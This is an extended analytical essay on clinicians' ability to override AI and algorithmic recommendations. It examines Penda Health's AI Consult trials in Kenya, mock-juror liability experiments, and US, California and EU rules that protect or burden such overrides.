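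Some of this difference exists because doctors prescribe treatment and nurses generally carry it out. Even with no software involved, a nurse would have to ask before changing a doctor's own order. But when an alert sets off a standing protocol, the nurse may need a doctor's permission to depart from instructions that no doctor has considered for that patient. Asking the nurse to call is then reasonable only if a doctor is free to answer.

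A National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses gives a rough idea of how often nurses lack the authority to override an algorithm. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% of respondents, about 250, said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those 250, about 43 could override the algorithm, 85 needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 78 could not override it at all. The union was already campaigning on the issue, and its survey covered decisions about staffing as well as care.

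Rank also matters when the nurse agrees with the alert. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a hospital where nurses had to phone a doctor when a sepsis system flagged a patient. The system did not explain its warnings, so the nurses collected extra evidence "to arm ourselves for that phone call." A doctor who saw the same warning could have acted on it without persuading anyone.

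The pressure also depends on a nurse's experience. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. A California nurse told The Sacramento Bee (2025) that pop-ups warn nurses when a medication is late, even if they are still discussing it with a doctor. She said a nurse without confidence "might just do it because the computer tells you." Requiring a doctor's approval would discourage a less confident nurse from objecting far more than it would discourage Hart.

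Researchers at Columbia University built a model called Concern that predicts a patient's decline from how often nurses check on the patient and what kind of checks they make. Early results suggested that it gives warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. The model works because nurses pay closer attention to patients who worry them, often before the vital signs change. If nurses learned to wait for an alert before checking, the model would have less data, and hospitals could lose information they already have.

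## An AI adviser in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has built an adviser called AI Consult into its medical record system. AI Consult uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and can comment on almost any part of a visit, whereas a sepsis alert looks for one condition. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who study for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

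Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one clinician, Vyonne Njeri, examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow warning to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says the tool's advice is helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

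### From a note to a warning

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives clinicians advice without being asked. The software sends the record to the model each time the clinician types in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and moves on, and the answer comes back as a colour.

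- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician chooses whether to open the advice.
- Red means a possible safety problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before going on.

After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician can change the plan or leave it alone, without writing a reason or getting anyone's approval. If the clinician changes something, the model checks the record again. In the software, ignoring a red warning therefore takes one click. Following it is often more work, because the clinician may have to examine the patient again or order another test.

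An early design checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. Penda also relaxed the model's criteria for gaps in the patient's history, because testers were getting too many red warnings about them.

### The 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult, which left 57 with the tool and 49 without it. For the second group, the model ran in the background and recorded warnings that nobody saw.

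A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 for history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main part of the study, from March onwards, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult and treatment errors 13% less common.

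In absolute terms, that is about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and 7.2 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Either care was poor in both groups or the raters were strict. When two of the physician raters assessed the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

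Since the raters did not know who had the tool, their disagreements should not have favoured either group. But longer notes might have favoured the clinicians with AI Consult, who wrote about 600 characters per note at the end of the study, compared with 490 for those without it. The raters saw only the records, so a clinician who examined a child's ears but did not write it down would look careless. Some of the improvement could therefore be in the notes rather than the care.

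Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Their reports may also be a poor measure of quality, because patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones.

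OpenAI had an interest in a favorable result. It sells the model, paid for the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. Penda also had an interest because it designed the tool.

### Getting clinicians to act on red warnings

Penda already knew that clinicians might not use an adviser just because they had one. Its earlier version, offered in 2024, gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months, helped by training and by colleagues who promoted it. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, so an overconfident clinician would not get the advice. By contrast, *Prospective evaluation of a large language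 model clinical decision support system* found that use of such a tool declined steadily over four weeks in a pilot in a hospital emergency department.

The 2025 version gave advice without being asked, but at first clinicians often did not act on it. Penda measured the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on any part of the visit was red. At the start of the study the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, although one group could not see the warnings. Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, judged them generally good and began a campaign in March.

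Respected clinicians at each clinic, whom Penda called peer champions, showed colleagues how they used the tool and coached them every week. In training sessions, clinical leaders presented cases in which a red warning had improved care. Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their peers they fell into, and it publicly recognized clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Unlike the former naviHealth employees, Korom and colleagues mention no discipline or loss of pay. Penda's method is closer to the peer-comparison emails about antibiotics. A clinician who leaves a warning unresolved gets a worse score, a consequence that the software alone does not impose.

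The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The table shows how much less common errors were with AI Consult before and during the campaign.

| Type of error | February, before the campaign | March and April, during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
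| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues credit the campaign with much of this improvement. They may be right, but the plausible ranges for the two periods overlap, and chance could account for the whole difference in diagnosis and treatment. In February, Penda also fixed software problems that had made the model's answers arrive too late to be useful and kept some red warnings from appearing reliably. Clinicians would therefore probably have followed more warnings in March even without coaching.

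### When the red warning is wrong

A visit can end in red because the clinician never noticed the warning, noticed it but did not read it, or read it and had a good reason to disagree. Korom and colleagues list all three, but all three count equally in the score.

One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If the injection was right, the clinician could keep it and accept a worse score, switch to tablets that the patient would vomit up, or reword the note until the warning went away. The last two options improve the score, but only the first is both honest and good for the patient.

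The physicians who rated the visits found a treatment error in 68% of those where the model's final treatment rating was red, compared with 34% where it was green. A red warning on treatment was therefore informative, but the physicians found no error in nearly a third of the treatments left in red. For tests, the colour did not predict errors, which they found in 29% of red cases and 31% of green ones. A clinician who ordered more tests to clear a red warning would have improved the score, with no evidence that care was better.

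Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in this group and did not fall among clinicians without the tool. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to give better care. They may also have been learning to write notes that the model would not flag red, and the left-in-red rate does not separate the two effects.

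The 2025 paper does not count the times clinicians rightly rejected a warning or wrongly obeyed one. It reports that none of the 12 safety reports filed during the study involved advice that caused harm. In three of the seven reports from the group with the tool, following a warning would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these three concerned a baby who died after red warnings recommended oxygen, though the clinician may never have seen them. But staff file safety reports when something has visibly gone wrong, so a needless drug prescribed to clear a warning would probably not appear in them.

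Clinicians did sometimes follow potentially harmful advice from the earlier version, which they did not have to open. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians had adopted the advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. Since these clinicians had asked for the advice and could ignore it, overtrust is a more likely explanation than pressure.

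### The 2026 randomized trial

In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which reports a trial designed mainly to measure patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

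Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures but not a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says detecting a modest benefit would take about 139,000 people.

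The results broadly agree with those of 2025. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. More specific measures did not clearly improve, including correct use of antibiotics, treatment of new cases of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Some of these patient groups were small, but the pattern again suggests notes may have improved more than care.

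The two studies reported different effects on visit length. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the model had responded many times. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add about an hour and 40 minutes. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The studies may have measured visits differently, and clinicians had more practice by the time of the trial.

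The trial also provides a count of overrides, which the earlier paper lacked. The physicians rated the advice in 1,000 red warnings and recorded whether the clinician had followed it. The table combines their ratings into three groups.

| Rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
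| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the bad warnings and 22% of the good ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they followed 25 of the 42 bad warnings at least partly. Most of the warnings they rejected were good, because bad ones were so rare.

These numbers are a reason to press clinicians to comply. A campaign that made them follow all 17 of the bad warnings they had rightly rejected would still reduce the number of mistakes if it also got them to follow at least 18 of the 206 good ones. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and following unsafe advice may do much more damage than ignoring a reminder about a missing detail. The physicians also judged from records, so a clinician who knew that the pharmacy had run out of a drug might have seemed to reject good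 advice for no reason.

Penda could keep most of the benefit without discouraging justified rejections by having a senior clinician review a sample of visits left in red and remove the justified ones from the score. Without this correction, a very low score may mean that a clinician is following bad warnings too. By the end of the 2025 study, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest scores were leaving no visits in red. If the first response is red in 35 of every 100 visits and about 4% of red warnings are bad, a clinician will get one or two bad warnings per 100 visits and should sometimes leave one unresolved.

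The trial added no incentives or enforcement, but it cannot show what happens without a campaign. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, so many clinicians had probably already been coached. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably also used the tool, and anything they had learned from it would make the tool look less effective. Penda also continued its usual audits and feedback.

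OpenAI had less influence over this study, which the Gates Foundation paid for. OpenAI had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, but it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

A study in two Nigerian clinics addressed the problem of judging care from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers draft a plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback, and then revise the plan if they wished. Physicians at the clinic examined the same patients and assessed both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The recorded first plan also shows which advice each worker accepted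 or rejected, and a physician who has seen the patient can judge that choice better than one who has only the notes.

After the 2025 study, Robert Korom told TIME that the findings had changed the standard of care Penda expects: "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." His colleague Sarah Kiptinness described plans for more individual feedback, such as telling a clinician who manages pregnancies well which areas of children's care to study. Such feedback would help a clinician more than a single left-in-red rate, provided someone first checks whether the model was right.

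## Blame for departing, and laws that protect it

A clinician at Penda who leaves a red warning unresolved gets a worse score. A US clinician who dismisses a warning may have to defend that decision to a jury or a licensing board if the patient is harmed. Since 2024, medical regulators, two US senators and the California legislature have tried to settle who should be held responsible for a rejected recommendation. The senators and the legislature also addressed whether an employer may punish a clinician for rejecting one.

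### How malpractice law treats software's advice

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that care fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in similar circumstances, and expert witnesses usually explain it to the jury. A software recommendation is one of those circumstances, much like a colleague's opinion, and does not set the standard by itself.

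Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 100 mg, and a patient comes to harm after taking it.

| Software recommends | Doctor gives | Doctor's likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 100 mg | Safest, with usual practice and the software both in support |
| 100 mg | 150 mg | Most exposed, having departed from both |
| 150 mg | 150 mg | Exposed, because the software's advice does not excuse unusual care |
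| 150 mg | 100 mg | Mostly protected, even if 150 mg would have been better |

Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that doctors run the least legal risk if they use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway.

On this view, the law penalizes clinicians for departing from usual care, not for departing from software. Most order sets and protocols recommend usual care, so departing from them usually means departing from usual care as well. But when a model recommends something unusual for a particular patient, a clinician can reject the recommendation and still follow usual care. The standard can also change. Once most hospitals use a tool to look for bleeding in the brain, experts may testify that a competent radiologist takes its findings seriously.

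Nurses and doctors don't bear this risk equally. A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of the nurses it employs, so a nurse who overrides an alert probably has more reason to fear losing her job or licence than having to pay damages.

### What mock jurors think

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether ordinary people judge doctors as the table predicts. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults, each participant read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. The participants then judged the doctor's decision.

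When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, which fits the legal theory. Under that theory, a doctor who rejects advice to give nonstandard care and gives standard care instead should also be much safer than one who follows the advice. But participants gave doctors who rejected such advice no similar protection. They seem to have treated the AI's advice as a reason in its own right, which could offset the usual advantage of standard care.

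All four stories included an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether accepting its advice protects a doctor or rejecting it puts the doctor at risk. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) added a comparison without AI in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that the AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

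| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 higher for the cancer when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. It was only 6 and 2 points lower when the radiologist had agreed with the AI, and chance could explain those differences. Rejecting an AI that was right therefore hurts the radiologist much more than following one that was wrong helps.

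This is close to the penalty *d* in the model of costly departure, because it applies only when the departure was a mistake. But the experiment did not test the case where a radiologist reports a bleed that the AI did not flag and sends the patient for a needless operation, so it cannot show whether the penalty is smaller for departing from an "all clear" than for departing from an alarm.

Some participants also learned how often the AI's alarms were false. In the brain-bleed case, this cut the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist who had disagreed with the AI from 72.9% to 48.8%, though the effect was much smaller in the cancer case. Without that information, a juror may assume that an alarm is nearly always right. A hospital that measures its tool's false alarms could therefore reduce the legal risk of rejecting an alarm, if jurors are shown the figures.

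In a later experiment by the same group, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan first without the AI and then again with its result. Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's result may therefore help in court as well as in research, although a second reading takes time.

These percentages are not forecasts of verdicts, because participants read a short story and answered alone, with no expert witnesses, cross-examination or other jurors to argue with. Deliberation could eliminate the effect or enlarge it. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from the people who judged the brain-bleed case, a majority would favour the patient before any discussion in 56% of juries when there had been no AI, and in 92% when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. The 17-point difference between individuals could therefore become a 36-point difference between juries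 if they simply followed their first majority.

Most malpractice claims also end without a trial, because they are settled or the patient drops the case. Every scenario in the two experiments began with an injured patient and a lawsuit, so the experiments can't show how likely a departure is to lead to an injury or a lawsuit. Clinicians deciding whether to override a recommendation have to guess, and those who have heard about one ruinous case may guess too high.

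### What medical regulators tell doctors to write down

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. The federation holds that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations, and that merely following a recommendation may fall short of the standard of care.

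Its advice on explanations is less even-handed. A doctor who follows the AI should be prepared to give a rationale, while one who departs from it should document the rationale and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly. If a doctor rejects four of 20 recommendations in a day and each note takes two minutes, the doctor spends eight minutes documenting the rejections and no time explaining the 16 acceptances unless somebody asks about them later.

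The note can also protect the doctor. A reason written at the time is more convincing than one offered two years later under questioning, so a careful doctor might write it without being told to. But the guidance doesn't prompt doctors who accept a bad recommendation to think in the same way, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that they need the prompt at least as much as doctors who depart from one.

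Requiring a note for every acceptance as well would equalize the burden but probably produce thousands of copied sentences. A more practical rule would require a note when the stakes are high, so a doctor would explain any decision about a risky drug, whether or not it followed the recommendation. The federation's guidance is not law and is written for doctors, so nurses need another source of protection.

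### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 9 October 2025. The bill would require hospitals, clinics and insurers that use clinical decision support to have a policy that lets health professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge that doing so is right for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The professionals must be acting within their scope of practice, the set of tasks their licence permits.

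The employer would also have to:

- train staff in how the software works, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it;
- let staff report faulty outputs, and review those reports;
- set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union, which would meet at least every three months;
- forbid the sharing of override data about an identifiable professional, or about a group small enough for others to work out who is in it.

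The last rule could matter most in practice, but the bill does not define "sharing." If the term includes a monthly report to a nurse's own manager, the rule would end the dashboards that compare clinicians' override rates. If it covers only disclosure outside the organization, the rule would change little for the nurse. The broader reading would also have a drawback, since Penda's coaching relied on comparing clinicians' rates. Employers could still review how the software performs.

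The bill would also ban retaliation, which it defines to include dismissal, demotion, a bad performance review, a more burdensome schedule, the loss of a promotion and the loss of permission to work from home. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation and ten times as much for repeat violations. Workers could sue in federal court for back pay or up to three times their losses, even if their contract had an arbitration clause.

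The burden of proof could decide many of these disputes. For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burdens of proof from a law that protects airline whistleblowers. The worker must show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Suppose a hospital suspends a nurse a week after an override and says the reason was late paperwork. If the nurse showed that the override contributed to the suspension, the hospital would need solid evidence that it suspends other nurses for equally late paperwork.

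Unlike the later California bills, this one expressly covers insurers' staff who decide on coverage. A licensed naviHealth coordinator who extended a stay beyond the predicted date would arguably be overriding the software, and the company could not punish her for that. The company might reply that it had applied a target to her average and had not objected to any single decision. But her individual extensions raised that average, so the reply looks weak if the law requires only that the overrides contributed to the punishment.

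The bill does not change malpractice law. A professional who wrongly overrides a recommendation could still face a negligence claim, and the limits on override data would not apply to that claim. This exception seems right for injured patients, who may need the record to find out what happened. It also means that a lawyer suing a hospital could see a nurse's overrides even though her manager might not.

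The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

The California legislature did pass a ban on retaliation. Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, with the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation as co-sponsors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), Ortega argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI that may be opaque or wrong, and that workers risk being blamed when they follow advice that fails.

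The version that the committee considered in April would have required employers to give workers a detailed description of each tool, covering its inputs, training data, validation and known risks. It would also have barred employers from using technology to replace or limit a worker's professional judgment in patient care. Associations of doctors, hospitals, health plans and businesses opposed the bill as too broad, saying it would burden even basic medication alerts. Technology groups objected that software for finding tumours already benefits patients by doing part of the work that used to rely on radiologists' judgment.

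Ortega accepted amendments in April that removed the ban on replacing judgment, and others in late August that removed the disclosure rules. The ban on retaliation stayed, but the April amendments narrowed it to punishment "based solely on" an override or on following the software. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) records that, before that change, members of one of its committees had worried that the wording might shield employees from professional accountability altogether.

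GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the text of the bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom. The bill protected workers who provide direct patient care, but they still had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures. An employer could not, however, rely on a policy that required workers to accept the software's output or forbade them to override it. A worker could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

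The bill's other half concerned lawsuits. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the causal link between an earlier mistake and the harm, so whoever made the earlier mistake owes nothing. Suppose a vendor's faulty model recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse fails to catch it, and the patient's losses come to $1 million. The vendor might argue that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause, and if a court agreed, the vendor would pay none of the $1 million.

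California already forbids defendants to argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from arguing that a human should have stopped the harm. The vendor could still have asked the jury to divide the fault, perhaps 60% to itself and 40% to the hospital and its nurse.

This part protects clinicians who follow a model's advice. If a vendor can avoid liability by blaming the clinician who failed to object, it has less reason to fix its model, and the clinician bears the risk of following bad advice as well as rejecting good advice.

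A coalition of doctors, hospitals, health plans and others argued in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), sent to senators on 18 August, that the bill would let workers override software without review or supervision. The coalition also warned that a hospital could face liability for disciplining a clinician or using peer review after a mistake. After the veto, the association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* described the bill as prohibiting action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed."

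The final text does not support the strongest form of these claims. A hospital could have disciplined a nurse who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient, because it would have been disciplining her for skipping the examination. The objection is more serious when the nurse examined the patient, honestly disagreed with the alert and was badly wrong. Her override and her failure of judgment are then the same act, and the hospital could not easily have shown that it was punishing only the failure of judgment.

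The Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 51 votes to 16 on 31 August, and Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, he objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He also praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

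The first reason is strong, but it can justify a tougher law as easily as it can justify having no law. Employers rarely act for a single reason. If a hospital suspended a nurse for an override and for late paperwork, it could say that the override was not the sole reason, and she would probably lose. The word "solely" was added to the bill to meet concerns that the bill went too far, and it then became a ground for the veto. The federal bill avoids this problem by requiring only that the override contributed to the employer's decision, though hospitals would surely resist that test.

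The second reason is weaker, because the bill stated that the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. The commissioner would have had to decide why the employer acted, which labour officials do routinely. The commissioner could have asked whether the hospital also disciplined nurses who made similar mistakes when no software was involved. But if the hospital said that no competent nurse would have ignored the alert, a commissioner without some medical knowledge might find it hard to tell whether that was a sincere reason or a pretext. The federal bill would give much the same task to the Labor Department. Access to an independent clinical reviewer would help either agency.

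### The California laws that he signed

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, by Assembly Member Mia Bonta. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed staff can still exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. These providers may not use AI to perform clinical functions that legally require a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

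The California Nurses Association sponsored this bill too, but opposition faded as the wording softened. In April, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed the bill's ban on AI that replaces judgment to a duty to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software. The California Hospital Association objected that a hospital cannot "ensure" what happens in a clinician's mind. The final law requires only reasonable steps to preserve the ability to judge independently. The hospital association then became neutral, as did the Medical Board of California in its *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, was also neutral, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language account of a Mercury News report. Neither Bonta's spokesman nor the nurses' association could give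 the Mercury News an example of a current AI use that the law would stop.

AB 1979 does not define reasonable steps or ban retaliation. Violations by doctors go to the state's medical boards, and licensing boards can seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The new section sets no specific penalty for a hospital that makes overriding slow or risky. A hospital could plausibly meet the duty with a written policy that staff may use their own judgment, and nobody yet knows whether a regulator would also look at how long an override takes. Telling staff clearly that they will not be disciplined for a reasonable override would cost little and would address the kind of confusion that arose at UC Davis.

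SB 503, one of two other new laws that help indirectly, also starts in January 2027. It requires developers to give hospitals documentation on how their decision support tools perform, including tests for bias, and requires hospitals to monitor the tools' effects. These records could help a clinician show that an alarm was often wrong, although the law is not meant to protect overrides. Such evidence made a large difference to mock jurors in the brain-bleed case. However, the documents go to the hospital, while the early version of AB 2575 would have given much of this information to workers.

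SB 947 applies to employers in general from July 2027. According to Holland & Knight's summary, it bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based only on the output of scoring software, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. This could stop a hospital from punishing a nurse just because a program rated her compliance as low. But a supervisor's review might be enough corroboration, and a simple count of her overrides might not qualify as scoring.

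### Rules for the software

European and federal US rules mostly regulate how the product is designed. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include much medical software, so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse any output. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

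The word "authority" could matter a great deal to a nurse, who has little of it if every override needs a doctor's consent. But a hospital might comply by making the doctor the overseer and leaving the nurse to carry out the protocol. The Act also does not forbid employers from counting overrides or demanding explanations for them.

These duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, which is the usual route for diagnostic software.

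The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* in January 2026. US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. This gives developers an incentive to show how their software reaches its recommendations. The revised guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Software that warns of time-critical emergencies is generally still regulated as a device.

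An explanation can help clinicians depart from a recommendation much more quickly, and it could have helped the UC Davis nurse who did not know what had set off her alert. But the FDA's guidance determines which products need FDA review and does not give clinicians a right to override them. Similarly, Medicare's rule on individual assessment restricts how insurers decide but does not protect staff who disagree.

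### One nurse and one alert

In a hypothetical case, a nurse in a California hospital has a patient with a racing pulse after surgery. A machine-learning model raises a sepsis alert, and the protocol calls for a blood test. She has examined him and thinks the cause is pain. To cancel the test, she must type a reason and reach a doctor by phone, and her override will appear in a monthly report to her manager. If she is wrong, she may face discipline and his family may sue.

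| Rule | Costs it could remove or reduce | Costs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Medical boards' 2024 guidance | None for her, because it addresses doctors | All of them |
| Right to Override Act, if passed | Discipline, slow overrides and perhaps the monthly report | The typed reason and the lawsuit |
| AB 2575, had Newsom signed it | Discipline based solely on the override | The reason, the call, the report and the lawsuit |
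| AB 1979, from 2027 | Perhaps a rule that leaves her no real choice | Most of them, including discipline |
| EU Article 14, if she worked in Europe | A design that makes overriding impossible | The reason, the report, discipline and the lawsuit |
| FDA guidance | Some of the time needed to understand an alert | Everything after she has decided |

The most far-reaching proposals deal with punishment, which may never happen, while every override requires typing and a telephone call. If a clinician overrides 200 alerts a year at 15 minutes each, she spends 50 hours on them, even if her manager supports every decision. Only the federal bill addresses speed directly, and the word "timely" would still allow a required call if a doctor answers promptly.

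The nurse's scope of practice also limits her protection. The federal bill and AB 2575 both protect decisions within a worker's scope of practice, and AB 1979 uses the same phrase. A doctor who cancels a blood test is clearly acting within scope. But if the test counts as a doctor's standing order, the hospital may argue that the nurse had no authority to cancel it, and that she was disobeying an order, not overriding software. The protection would then be weaker for nurses, who need permission to disagree more than doctors do.

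Coverage also depends on what kind of software raised the alert. The federal bill includes algorithms built on clinical guidelines, so it would cover a fixed score such as qSOFA. The final California texts cover only artificial intelligence, which they define as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output. The EU's Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If a simple point score had raised the same alert and triggered the same blood test, the nurse would have faced the same decision but might have had no claim under the California texts or the EU's Act.
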